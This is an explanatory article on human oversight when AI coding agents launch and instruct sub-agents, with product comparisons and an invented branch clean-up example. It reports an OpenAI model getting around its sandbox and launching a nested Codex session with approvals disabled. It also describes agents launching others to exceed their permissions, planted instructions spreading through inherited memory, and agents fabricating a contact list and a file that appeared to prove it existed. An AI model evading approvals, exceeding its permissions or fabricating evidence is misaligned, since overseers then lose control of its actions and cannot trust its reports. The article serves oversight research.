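# Human oversight of AI agents that launch and instruct other agents

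## How one agent starts and instructs another

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, planning a step, using a tool and reading the result, until it finishes or someone stops it. Programmers use such agents to search, edit and test code. In several widely used products, an agent can also start other agents, write their instructions and collect their results, often without a person approving the launch or reading the instructions first. Human oversight of these systems concerns what a person can still see, decide and stop when agents instruct other agents. The best-documented cases are coding tools, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands and OpenCode, so most of the evidence comes from programming.

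The model only produces text. The harness is everything around the model that turns that text into action, and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. When the model needs to read a file or run a command, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and its inputs. The harness carries out the call and returns the result, so the tool call is the obvious place to put a check. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the tool call to the system call, the fixed channel through which an ordinary program reaches the disk or the network.

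The model works from its context, which is text made up of standing instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of earlier tool calls. Context has a limited size. A session is one run of an agent, with its own context and permissions.

Harnesses restrain agents in a few standard ways. With an approval prompt, a person allows or refuses an action before it runs. The permission mode determines which actions run freely, which go to review and which the harness blocks. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code has a default mode with prompts, a mode that accepts file edits without asking, a mode in which a second model reviews commands, a read-only planning mode and a mode that skips nearly all prompts. A sandbox is a technical boundary on the files, programs and networks an agent can reach, and it holds whether or not a person is present.

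### One delegation, step by step

Codex is a good example because OpenAI documents the procedure and publishes the code. In a typical request from *Subagents*, a page of OpenAI's Codex manual, a developer asks for a review of a proposed code change on six points, including security, bugs and unreliable tests. The developer wants one agent per point and a summary once all of them have finished. The session that receives this request becomes the orchestrator, the agent that splits a task and hands out the parts. Here the developer has already specified the split, but with a looser request ("check this change thoroughly, use several agents") the model would have to choose the parts itself.

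An agent starts another with an ordinary tool call. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a source-code study of thirteen open-source coding agents, lists the tools that Codex gives its model for this: `spawn_agent` to start a sub-agent, `send_input` to give it further instructions, `wait` to pause until results arrive, `resume_agent` to resume an earlier sub-agent, and `close_agent` to close one. The names vary. Barbaste and colleagues found two generations of these tools in the July 2026 code, and the harness picks one according to the model in use. When the model calls `spawn_agent` with a task, the harness reserves a slot, copies the parent's sandbox and execution rules to the sub-agent, and opens a new thread for it. The harness also sets how much of the parent's conversation the sub-agent receives, which can be all of it, the last few turns or nothing. When it copies history, it keeps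 the user's messages and the final answers but drops the tool calls and reasoning in between.

A sub-agent that starts with an empty context depends heavily on the instructions it receives. Sub-agents in Claude Code normally start this way. Each one gets its own standing instructions, a task message from Claude, and in most cases the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the repository's state, but not the conversation or the files Claude has already read. If the user said earlier that a folder was off limits, the sub-agent learns this only if Claude repeats it or an instruction file contains it.

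The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every message to a sub-agent state the exact question, the permitted sources and actions, the form of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. It also warns against delegating "fix everything". OpenAI recommends specifying only how to divide the work, whether to wait for all the agents, and what to return. This advice is sensible, and people can follow it when they write their requests. But a model usually writes the message that reaches the sub-agent, and it may leave out some of what the person specified.

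Once started, the sub-agent plans, calls tools and reads results in the same kind of loop as its parent. If a Codex sub-agent needs approval, the prompt appears in the user's terminal, labeled with the thread it came from, even if the user is looking at the main conversation. The orchestrator can send corrections in the meantime.

When a sub-agent finishes, its result is reported to the agent that requested it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run through chat applications, has an unusually explicit format for this report. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, the harness passes the requesting agent the sub-agent's latest visible reply, a status (success, failure, timeout or unknown), some statistics on time and tokens, and an instruction to rewrite the result in a normal assistant voice. Codex waits until all the requested results are in and returns one consolidated response. The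 developer who asked for six reviews therefore reads a single text that the orchestrator wrote from six reports, each written by a sub-agent from its own work.

### Four ways a launch can begin

The review above began with an explicit request, which is the most conservative arrangement. In May 2026, OpenAI still stated that Codex starts a sub-agent only when the user explicitly asks for one. A user who asks for a sub-agent does not always write its instructions. In Claude Code, a user can @-mention a particular sub-agent to guarantee that it runs, but Claude still writes the task message. OpenClaw also has a typed command that lets the user both launch a sub-agent and write its task.

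Increasingly, the model decides when to delegate. Claude Code delegates by default whenever a task seems to match the description of an available sub-agent, and Anthropic suggests adding a phrase such as "use proactively" to the description to encourage this. By September 2026 OpenAI had widened its rule for Codex, which may now also delegate when a project's instructions or a skill (a packaged set of instructions that an agent can load) call for it. Such cases fall between a user's request and the model's own decision, because someone other than the current user may well have written the instructions months earlier. At the "Ultra" setting, the model delegates suitable work on its own initiative. Researchers also train models to delegate. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), the model learns when to delegate, how many sub-agents to start and what task to give each, with all the agents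 in the resulting tree trained together.

A sub-agent can also launch its own sub-agents. Anthropic added this to Claude Code in June 2026, announcing chains of up to five levels in *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026*. Anthropic's example is a reviewing sub-agent that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. Only the top sub-agent's summary returns to the main conversation. OpenClaw turns nesting off by default. If the user enables it, each level receives reports only from the agents directly below it.

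The last way to start an agent bypasses the harness's launch tool. Many agents are ordinary programs, so an agent with shell access can start them by typing a command. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system designed to do this, in which the parent writes a script that creates sub-agents and runs them in parallel through its shell tool. The stated advantage is that the method scales to thousands of sub-agents, because the script avoids the limit on how many tool calls a model can make in one turn. Two of the systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Pi and Hermes, also start some of their agents as separate operating-system processes. A harness that counts calls to its launch tool would therefore seem to miss launches of this kind, unless it also recognises what the shell command does.

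Agents can also start on a schedule or through another automatic trigger. Li and colleagues found this feature in all five widely used agents they checked, although it is partial or off by default in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Scheduled sessions are often headless, meaning the harness has no screen on which to show an approval prompt. When Codex cannot show a prompt, any action that needs a new approval fails, and the error goes back to the parent workflow.

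### Who controls the decision in different products

Five of the thirteen agents in Rombaut's comparison can explicitly start sub-agents. He thinks their different mechanisms reflect different assumptions about who should control delegation. He left out Claude Code because Anthropic has not published its source code. Barbaste and colleagues used a circulated snapshot of that code, and found some form of delegation in nine of the eleven systems they compared. The table draws on both studies.

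| Product | How a launch comes about | What the harness settles in advance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | The model calls the launch tool; a setting allows no delegation, delegation on explicit request, or proactive delegation | Sandbox and execution rules, copied from the parent | Rombaut; Barbaste and colleagues |
| Claude Code | The model calls the launch tool and can start several sub-agents at once | Tools, permission mode and turn limit for each type of sub-agent | Barbaste and colleagues |
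| OpenCode | The model picks a specialist from a list (build, plan, explore, general) | Which specialists exist and which tools each may use | Rombaut |
| Gemini CLI | The user names an agent, or the model calls one from a registry | Tools for each agent, a turn limit and a deadline | Rombaut; Barbaste and colleagues |
| Mistral Vibe | The model calls a task tool and waits for the answer | Only one type of sub-agent, for exploring code, is available | Barbaste and colleagues |
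| Hermes | The model calls a delegation tool | A sub-agent never gets a tool that its parent lacks | Barbaste and colleagues |
| Pi | An optional extension starts a separate process | The core product has no launch tool at all | Barbaste and colleagues |

In most rows of the table, the model decides when to launch a sub-agent and writes its instructions. The products differ mainly in which sub-agents the model can choose. Codex lets the model compose almost any sub-agent within the parent's sandbox, while OpenCode has it select from predefined roles and Mistral Vibe offers only one. A person who wants control over launches in these systems gets most of it by changing the available choices beforehand.

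When Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, sub-agents in all three also inherited their parent's permissions. Users can sometimes narrow these permissions for particular types of sub-agent. In Claude Code, however, if the parent runs in the mode that skips prompts or the one that accepts edits, that mode overrides any stricter mode set in the sub-agent's definition.

Both source-code studies go out of date quickly. Rombaut describes a delegation mechanism in OpenHands that had disappeared by the time Barbaste and colleagues read the July 2026 code, and its replacement closely resembles Claude Code's. Both studies show what the software permits, but neither measured how often models launch sub-agents in daily use or how well they choose.

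### Why people use sub-agents, and the price in tokens

The first reason Anthropic gives for using sub-agents is to keep unneeded text out of the main conversation. A sub-agent can search a large codebase or read a long test log, then return a paragraph. Speed is another reason, since six reviews can run at the same time. Users can also give a sub-agent fewer tools than the main session has, or run it on a cheaper model. Anthropic recommends staying in the main conversation for quick changes and for work that needs a lot of back-and-forth, since a sub-agent that starts fresh may spend time gathering information the parent already has.

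A delegated task uses more tokens, the small units of text by which providers meter and bill a model's work, than a comparable run by a single agent, because each sub-agent does its own reading and makes its own tool calls. *Spine* (2026) identifies two further sources of waste. Splitting a task more finely produces more messages between agents, some of which contribute little but still take up room in the recipient's input. Agents also often process the same shared material again because the computer cannot reuse the earlier computation. Solid figures are scarce. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (2026), a post on a personal blog, puts Codex's Ultra setting at roughly two to three times the tokens of the base model. That is a rough guide at best, and Ultra also raises the model's reasoning effort to the maximum, so sub-agents cannot account for the whole difference.

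### An invented example: twelve repositories

Suppose a developer looks after twelve code repositories and types a single request to clean up the old branches in all of them. A branch is a separate line of work inside a repository. Teams accumulate dozens of branches, most of them no longer in use, but deleting one from the shared server can destroy work that nobody has yet merged into the main code.

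The orchestrator starts twelve sub-agents, one per repository. The developer never defined "old", so the orchestrator decides that a branch is old if it has had no new commits for ninety days, and writes this definition into each sub-agent's instructions. Each sub-agent then makes 30 tool calls. Twenty-five of them only list branches, read dates, or check what has already been merged. The other five delete something on the shared server, and each would bring up an approval prompt under the default permission mode.

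Altogether the one request produces 12 launches, 12 written instructions and 360 tool calls, of which 60 would normally wait for the developer's approval.

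## What people stop seeing and deciding when an agent gives the orders

A single agent cleaning up the twelve repositories one after another could also have done plenty of damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a search pattern for the ones to remove and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's account mentions no sub-agent, so an agent can evidently misread a vague request without any delegation.

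Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a single agent may forget earlier instructions or lose track of its goal as its context fills up during a long session. They treat these faults as a baseline that every multi-agent system inherits, and add failures that arise only when agents pass messages to one another. They rely on reasoning and invented examples, and do not estimate how often any of these failures occur. The baseline still matters because it is easy to blame sub-agents for problems that a single agent would have had anyway.

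### The orchestrator's words in the user's place

The harness labels the parts of a model's context as standing instructions, user messages, the model's own output or tool results. The model is supposed to take its task from the user's messages and to treat a file or web page as information.

When the orchestrator writes "delete all stale remote branches in this repository", the words appear in its own session as the input to a tool call, so they are recognisable as the model's output. The harness then starts the sub-agent and puts the same words where a user's message would go. Anthropic writes that inside the sub-agent, "the orchestrator's instruction is the user message", so the task looks fully authorised.

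The developer in the example never asked for deletions on the shared server. A reader can see this in the orchestrator's session, where the original request comes before the model's interpretation of it. The sub-agent's session shows only an order to delete remote branches and the deletions that followed. A second model that compares each action in that session with the user's message would treat the order as the user's message and find a perfect match, so Anthropic also checks the instruction when the orchestrator delegates the task.

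In Claude Code, a sub-agent treats messages from its parent as ordinary direction, but Anthropic specifies that no agent's message can count as the user's approval for a pending permission prompt or change a sub-agent's permission settings. A developer who has prompts switched on would therefore still get one for each deletion. Reports sent back to the parent also carry a header warning that any instructions or claims of approval inside them have no authority from the user. But problems arise when a reviewing model, a colleague reading the log a month later or the sub-agent itself has to judge what the person wanted.

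A related fault once affected the main session. If a user includes the keyword `ultracode` in a request, Claude writes a dynamic workflow, a script that launches and coordinates many agents. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.210 also accepted the keyword from a comment on a proposed code change that another program had relayed into the conversation. In principle, someone who could only comment on the code could have triggered a workflow. Claude Code now accepts the keyword only in text that a person typed.

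Single agents already face a similar problem in prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. With delegation, the problem can arise without an attacker, because every time the harness starts a sub-agent, it puts a model's words where the user's would normally go.

### Agreeing to a launch is not agreeing to what follows

Before a launch, a person can know the sub-agent's task, tools and permissions, but not which branches it will pick, because it has not looked at them yet.

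Suppose the developer had to approve all twelve launches, and one request read "remove stale branches from the billing repository". Most people would approve it. Several tool calls later, the sub-agent finds a branch named `payments-rewrite`, which has had no commits for four months because its author is on leave. Under the ninety-day definition, the branch is stale. The developer approved a task that can be read to include deleting it, but nobody asked them about this branch, and they might well have said no.

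Models also have trouble with this distinction. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewing model had let through, it found that the model had usually identified the danger but treated an earlier remark as consent. In one case, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent's proposed action was a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. In another, the user had approved a similar action before. Approving a launch leaves the same kind of evidence, since a person did consent, but to something vaguer than the action in question.

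Dynamic workflows let a single approval cover the most work. Before a run, the user sees the planned phases and can open the script. Approving the run may start dozens or even hundreds of agents. During the run, the user can give no input except to answer permission prompts, and the run pauses on its own only for those prompts and for usage limits. In auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user, Claude Code asks for approval only before the first workflow. It then saves that approval in the user's settings and starts later workflows without asking. If the user has turned on the `ultracode` setting for the whole session, Claude Code in auto mode doesn't ask before the first workflow either.

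In Codex's proactive mode, which Vaughan describes in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026), the user may not have consented to the launch of another agent, let alone to its actions.

Anthropic suggests that people who want to sign off between stages run each stage as its own workflow. The developer could have one workflow list the candidate branches, with each branch's last author and any unmerged work. After the developer removes any branches worth keeping from the list, a second workflow could delete only the ones that remain. Approving the second workflow would come close to approving the deletions themselves, because the developer would know which branches it was going to delete.

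A permission given during the run can also apply more widely than the person intended. Background sub-agents in Claude Code send their permission prompts to the main session, and each prompt names the sub-agent that sent it. If the user's answer covers more than that one call, it applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. A developer who gets bored after the third prompt and allows the delete command for the rest of the session has therefore approved the other 57 deletions, most of them in repositories they have not looked at. Codex reapplies the parent session's current sandbox and approval choices to each new sub-agent, even if that sub-agent's definition file sets different defaults.

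Standing permissions are also risky with a single agent, but in that case the person has at least been following the work the permission will cover.

### How "clean up old branches" loses its limits

The orchestrator in the example turned "clean up old branches" into "delete all stale remote branches", with "stale" meaning no commits for ninety days. With each change, it decided something the developer had left open. "Clean up" could have meant listing the branches, or archiving them first. "Old" could have meant already merged. The orchestrator also added "remote", though the developer had not mentioned the shared server, and "all", which rules out exceptions. The new instruction is easier to carry out because it is clearer than the original, but that clarity also makes it harder to recognise as a guess.

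Earlier that afternoon, the developer had also told Claude that branches starting with `hotfix/` belong to a customer and must stay. That limit is in the orchestrator's context, but if neither the orchestrator's message nor an instruction file repeats it, the sub-agent will delete the customer's branches while following its own instructions exactly.

A single agent can have a similar problem when it forgets the developer's sentence, but the sentence may still be in its context, where the agent could still act on it. After a bad handoff, the sentence is missing from the sub-agent's context, so a more careful sub-agent would do no better.

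The sub-agent also can't easily check with the user, because Claude Code doesn't give ordinary sub-agents the tool Claude uses to ask the user questions. A sub-agent that is unsure whether "remote" was intended can stop and say so in its report, or it can guess. Reid and colleagues warn that language-model agents tend to fill in what an ambiguous message leaves out. In one of their invented cases, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of danger but still fragile. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents they can use power normally. The surge in demand causes another blackout.

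A limit is more likely to be lost as the number of handoffs grows. Suppose, for illustration, that an orchestrator passes on a given limit 90% of the time. Over two levels, with each parent rewriting the instructions, the limit survives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. With twelve separately written messages on one level, all twelve contain it only 0.9¹², or about 28%, of the time. Real messages are not independent in this way, since an orchestrator may well reuse one text for every repository, in which case either all twelve messages mention the hotfix branches or none do.

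Claude Code reduces the problem by giving most sub-agents the project's instruction files, so a limit that the developer writes there does not depend on the orchestrator's message. The built-in sub-agents for exploring and planning skip these files, and users can make their own sub-agents skip them too. Anthropic reasons that most rules need not reach the sub-agent because the main conversation still has them when it reads the results. That works for a search, because the orchestrator can throw away a bad result, but not for a deletion, which has already happened by the time the orchestrator reads the result.

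The other feature is the fork, a sub-agent that inherits the entire conversation, so it would have the information about the hotfix branches. A fork can also cost less than a fresh sub-agent that needs the same background, because it reuses computation already done for its parent. Recent versions let Claude start forks on its own. But a fork cannot start another fork, so any sub-agent it launches again depends on what the fork writes for it.

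### Reading the summary instead of the work

The twelve sub-agents make 360 tool calls and write twelve reports. The orchestrator reads the reports and gives the developer one answer, perhaps "Removed 60 stale branches across 12 repositories." Even if that is accurate, it omits that one of the 60 branches held four months of unmerged work. The sub-agent may have seen this and left it out of its report as unimportant, or the orchestrator may have cut it for brevity.

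A single agent usually ends with a summary of its own work, and many users read nothing else. An orchestrator also writes a summary, but it knows the work only from other agents' reports, and with nesting, some of those reports are summaries of other reports. Reid and colleagues expect agents to accept such input without the sanity check a colleague might make. In their hypothetical example, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5 thousand units on a chart as 105 thousand, and the purchasing, production and shipping agents all act on the figure before any person notices.

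Some errors have come from the harness or from the orchestrator reporting too early. Anthropic acknowledges that before version 2.1.211, Claude sometimes reported results for a background sub-agent that had not finished. Before version 2.1.199, if a provider error ended a sub-agent's run, the error text could be returned as the sub-agent's findings. Anthropic has fixed both faults, but users of the older versions who read only the summary had little reason to suspect either one.

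The summary also comes only after all the sub-agents have reported, when the deletions are already done. A developer who wants to prevent a deletion has to catch it earlier, in the individual sessions.

Claude Code saves each sub-agent's full transcript in a separate file, and users can open a sub-agent's session while it runs. The progress view for workflows shows each agent's instructions, recent tool calls and result. But by default, Claude Code removes a background sub-agent's row from the main panel as soon as it succeeds, while a failed sub-agent's row stays for 30 seconds. The sub-agent that deleted `payments-rewrite` would count as a success. Claude Code also deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and the branch's author could still be on leave by then.

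### How the numbers grow

If every agent launches *b* others, down to a depth of *d* levels below the first agent, the total number of agents is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1), for b greater than 1.

The 1 is the first agent, *b* is the number of sub-agents it launches directly, *b*² is the number those sub-agents launch, and so on. The short form comes from multiplying the sum by *b* and subtracting the original sum, which cancels every term except the two at the ends.

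By default, OpenAI's Codex allows six open threads and a depth of one, which is enough for OpenAI's own example request, a review of a code change on six points. With b = 6 and d = 1, the formula gives (36 − 1)/5 = 7 agents. With d = 2, it gives (216 − 1)/5 = 43. Raising the depth from 1 to 2 therefore allows 42 sub-agents instead of 6, if each of the first six eventually launches six more. OpenAI advises most users to leave the depth alone because greater depth can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of launches. Claude Code allows three levels by default, down from the five that Anthropic announced in June 2026. With three levels and six launches per agent, there would be 259 agents.

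Real trees are rarely this regular. The branch clean-up has b = 12 and d = 1, which makes 13 agents. If each sub-agent also launched a checker for every branch it planned to delete, that would add 60 agents, for a total of 73.

The number of approval prompts depends on what the agents do as well as how many there are. The example of 60 prompts from one request (12 sub-agents with five deletions each) assumes that Claude Code is in Manual mode, which asks before most file edits, shell commands and network use. The configuration files still call this mode `default`, but Anthropic's *permission modes* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions. A developer who never changed the setting would therefore see few or none of the 60 prompts.

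One agent working through the twelve repositories would have produced the same 60 prompts, but in order, five from one repository and then five from the next. With twelve sub-agents running at once, a question about the billing repository may come between two about the website, and the developer has to recall the state of each before answering. At 30 seconds per prompt, answering them all takes half an hour, during which some sub-agents sit idle. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, describes this kind of review as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The article promotes Anthropic's alternative to prompts, but the half-hour estimate supports its point, and people also pay less attention as prompts pile up.

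Products mostly limit how many agents can run at the same time. In Claude Code, launching another sub-agent fails while 20 are running and works again once the count falls below 20. Anthropic sets no limit on how many sub-agents a session can launch in total. Claude Code also does not apply the concurrent limit when it resumes a finished sub-agent or when the user has turned on `ultracode`. OpenAI cautions that its thread limit does not remove the cost and unpredictability of deeper nesting.

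A cap of six agents running at once can still allow many agents in total. If each one takes ten minutes and another starts as soon as it finishes, 48 rounds of six, or 288 agents, can run in an eight-hour night. At five deletions each, they would delete 1,440 branches without exceeding the cap.

Anthropic limits each run of a dynamic workflow to 1,000 agents in total to stop runaway loops. With `ultracode` on, however, Claude can turn a single request into several runs, each with its own limit. Claude Code shows a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents, but the run continues unless someone stops it.

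## Recorded failures when agents launch agents

The branch clean-up is an invented example, and published reports of real failures are fairly scarce. A few failures happened while people were using agents for actual work. Researchers produced most of the others in tests, and some are still only predictions.

### The 2025 catalogue and what came after it

Much of the later work starts from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Cemri and colleagues studied records of cooperating agents and sorted the failures into 14 modes. The modes fall into three categories: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the size of the collection as 1,642 runs on seven frameworks.

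Several of the modes would fit the branch clean-up. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the catalogue to a different set of agents, lists "fail to ask for clarification" among them, and the orchestrator did this when it decided for itself what "old" meant. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, cite a finding that miscoordination between agents accounted for roughly a third of failures. But a label from the catalogue does not always identify the cause of a failure. For example, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports that with Gemini-3-Flash, one of the modes, repeating a step, occurred in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

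*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also quotes Cemri and colleagues' argument that better models would not be enough, because even capable agents can fail together in a badly organised system. That claim is hard to test on current products because both the models and the harnesses have changed. A more basic gap, for launches, is that none of the catalogue's three categories covers permissions or which agent may start or stop another.

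Later work has mostly made the catalogue larger or more specific. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives 26 detailed labels from 3,211 failed runs. A random sample of 50 runs recovered all the broad categories but only about 81% of the detailed labels, and the rarest labels took thousands of runs to find. A company that reads a few dozen of its own failed runs would therefore probably learn the common ways its agents fail but miss the unusual ones. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) builds a separate set of labels from each system's own records instead of using a fixed list.

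Other researchers try to identify which agent and which step caused a failure, and *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) surveys this work. The task is difficult partly because failed runs often finish without an error message, as *MAESTRO* (2026) reports. Language models that judged the same failed outputs also disagreed about the cause.

### A session started with approvals switched off

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the clearest recorded case of a launch that weakened oversight. OpenAI had given limited internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. It paused that access after the model did things that earlier evaluations had not caught, such as getting around its sandbox. OpenAI then added safeguards, including a monitor that reviews whole runs, and tested them by replaying a small set of internal tasks on which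 the model had misbehaved.

In one replay, the model started a second Codex session inside its own to reach a command-line tool for Linear, a project-tracking service. It added the flag `--yolo`, which turns off Codex's approval prompts and sandbox, though it could have done the job without the flag. The new monitor missed the launch, which OpenAI rated low severity, like everything else the monitor missed in these replays.

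That rating seems fair. OpenAI reports no damage from the nested session, and a far more serious incident happened the same month, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The case also comes from a test, and OpenAI cautions that a replay will not always reproduce what the model did the first time. OpenAI does not say whether the model ever launched such a session in live use.

How the model did it matters more than the harm, because a model that types the command for a new session can choose that session's sandbox and approval settings. A sub-agent started with Codex's launch tool gets its parent's settings instead. If one of the twelve sub-agents in the branch clean-up had typed such a command, its five deletions could have gone ahead without a prompt, even though the developer had left prompts on. An operating-system sandbox around the parent would normally still confine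 the new session, because a program usually passes such restrictions on to the programs it starts.

Reid and colleagues describe a more worrying version, in which an agent that lacks permission for an action sets up and launches another agent to take it. They call this a variant of the "confused deputy", a security term for a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. OpenAI's case is less serious because the flag gave the model nothing it needed.

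### Sub-agents that inherit too much

A launch can also go wrong when the harness works as designed. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) modelled what a sub-agent should receive from its parent, then looked for places where real frameworks give it more.

In this model, one main agent sits at the top and every other agent has exactly one parent, so the agents form a tree. Each sub-agent starts with a role, which determines the tools and services it may use, and a set of capabilities, such as launching agents, stopping agents or talking to the user. The parent may pass on all of its own memory, a selected part or none. Memory means whatever an agent can draw on, including the conversation and any saved notes. A sub-agent may last for a single task or persist beyond it.

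Cai and colleagues then state three invariants, which are rules that a correct system must never break.

- **Termination scope.** If agent *a* stops agent *b*, then *a* must have the capability to stop agents, and *a* must be either *b*'s parent or the main agent.
- **Memory isolation.** Write m(*a*) for the parent's memory and m(*b*) for the sub-agent's. With full inheritance, m(*b*) ⊆ m(*a*), so the sub-agent can hold nothing that its parent lacks. With partial inheritance, m(*b*) ⊆ σ(*a*, *b*), where σ(*a*, *b*) is the part the parent selected. With no inheritance, the sub-agent receives nothing from the parent.
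- **Resource access.** Access(*b*) ⊆ τ(ρ(*b*)), where ρ(*b*) is the sub-agent's role and τ(ρ(*b*)) is the set of resources approved for that role.

In the branch clean-up, these rules would prevent the sub-agent working on the billing repository from stopping the one working on the website. If its role covered only the billing repository, it also could not access the other eleven. The resource access rule is stricter than attenuation, which only requires that a sub-agent have no more authority than its parent. Under attenuation, an orchestrator with access to all twelve repositories could give that access to every sub-agent, although each needs only one.

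As written, the termination rule lets an agent in the middle of the tree stop the agents it launched, but not the agents those went on to launch. Only the main agent may stop agents at every level. Cai and colleagues allow explicit exceptions, and a system with several levels would probably need some.

They examined three open-source frameworks, OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero, and found four classes of failure.

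| Failure class | Rule broken | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted memory inheritance | Memory isolation | A sub-agent can receive the parent's whole conversation and tool settings | Limited, because a sub-agent starts from a prompt written for its role |
| No control over resources | Resource access | Sub-agents get every tool except those for managing sessions | Present but harder to exploit; Hermes asks the user before some critical commands |
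| Memory that goes out of date | Memory isolation, over time | Present | Present |
| Stopping a sibling | Termination scope | Present | Absent, because neither framework has the persistent kind of sub-agent involved |

Unrestricted inheritance causes the opposite problem to the lost `hotfix/` limit. A sub-agent that receives the whole conversation gets the information about the customer's branches, but also any instruction an attacker has planted there. Cai and colleagues show that if the main agent's memory contains a planted instruction and every launch copies the full memory, the instruction reaches every agent in the tree. They treat this as the worst case. A sub-agent that starts from a short, task-specific prompt receives the instruction only if the parent includes it.

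Sub-agents can have out-of-date memory even without an attack. Suppose that, two minutes into the run, the developer tells the orchestrator to keep anything belonging to the colleague on leave. Unless the orchestrator forwards the correction, the twelve sub-agents will keep following the instruction they received at launch, and the developer may reasonably believe that the matter is settled. Clean-up after an attack can also fail, because removing a planted instruction from the parent does not remove it from sub-agents that are already running.

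A sub-agent's ability to stop its siblings is mainly a danger when one sub-agent checks the work of others. An attacker who controls any of the checker's siblings could use that sibling to shut the checker down.

These failures come from tests that assume an attacker already controls one agent. Cai and colleagues demonstrated all four on OpenClaw version 3.13, mostly with default settings but with command-line access turned on. They assessed Hermes and Agent Zero by comparing their designs with OpenClaw's. They repeated the OpenClaw tests with MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and report that the failures occurred with all five models. They conclude that the fault lies in the framework and that changing the model does not meaningfully improve security.

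That is convincing for memory and tools, since the harness decides what a sub-agent receives before the model reads anything. It is less convincing for stopping a sibling, because the sub-agent's own model has to go along with the request, and a more careful model might refuse. Cai and colleagues also report no success rates, so readers can't tell whether a failure occurred every time or only occasionally.

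### Agents that keep running after a stop

If the developer notices that `payments-rewrite` is gone and stops the orchestrator, the twelve sub-agents may keep running. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2026 report that sub-agents can go on running, unseen and with nobody in charge of them, after someone terminates the agent that launched them. They blame gaps in how organisations track agents from launch to shutdown. They cite no incident, so this is a prediction, though a plausible one.

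Stopping the sub-agents might not be enough. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent may also have scheduled a later action, started an independent program or changed a saved instruction that other agents will read. A complete shutdown would have to cancel pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access, then check that nothing can restart. This depends on good records of what the agent started. If the records are incomplete, the person shutting it down may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping everything.

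The nearest evidence from everyday use concerns leftover programs. For each sub-agent, Codex can start a set of MCP servers, small helper programs that connect an agent to outside tools. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (2026), a blog post, collects bug reports in which these and other processes were left behind. One user with five MCP servers configured counted 1,319 leftover Codex processes and 1,537 orphaned processes of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. Together they took up about 37 gigabytes of memory and another 40 gigabytes of disk space used as overflow. *STDIO MCP Servers (Docker cmd) per sub-agent never release*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes MCP servers that remained until Codex itself closed.

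These reports show that a harness can fail to track what it has started. They do not show sub-agents still at work, because a leftover helper does not plan or choose actions, though it can slow a computer severely. Other tools have the same fault. In a test by Li and colleagues, the Claude and Gemini tools left background processes behind while Codex cleaned up, which suggests that the result depends on the version and the kind of process.

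*Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026), a user report, comes closer to the predicted failure. A user of the code editor Cursor complained that Claude Code instances launched in its terminal did not shut down. Cursor's staff suspected that their terminal was the cause, since the problem did not seem to occur in the computer's native one. Anthropic has fixed a separate fault in Claude Code itself that could silently undo a user's stop command when a background agent restarted automatically.

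Some agents are also designed to keep running after the user closes the window they were started in. Sessions dispatched from Anthropic's *agent view*, a screen for managing several Claude Code sessions, work this way. This is useful for long jobs, but a user who closes the window in alarm will not stop the work.

### Errors that start with the orchestrator

An orchestrator can do a lot of damage by planning badly, even when permissions and shutdown work. Reid and colleagues argue in their 2025 report that the orchestrator's weaknesses become bottlenecks for the whole system. If it splits the task poorly or picks the wrong specialist, the sub-agents generally can't see enough of the overall task to notice.

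Some test evidence now supports that prediction. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues describes an experiment by Barrak in which one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, so adding a critic does not remove the need for a good plan.

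The same report describes a case from outside the laboratory, in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work on shared projects, each with its own computer, email and memory. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file named to look like an export of it. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed.

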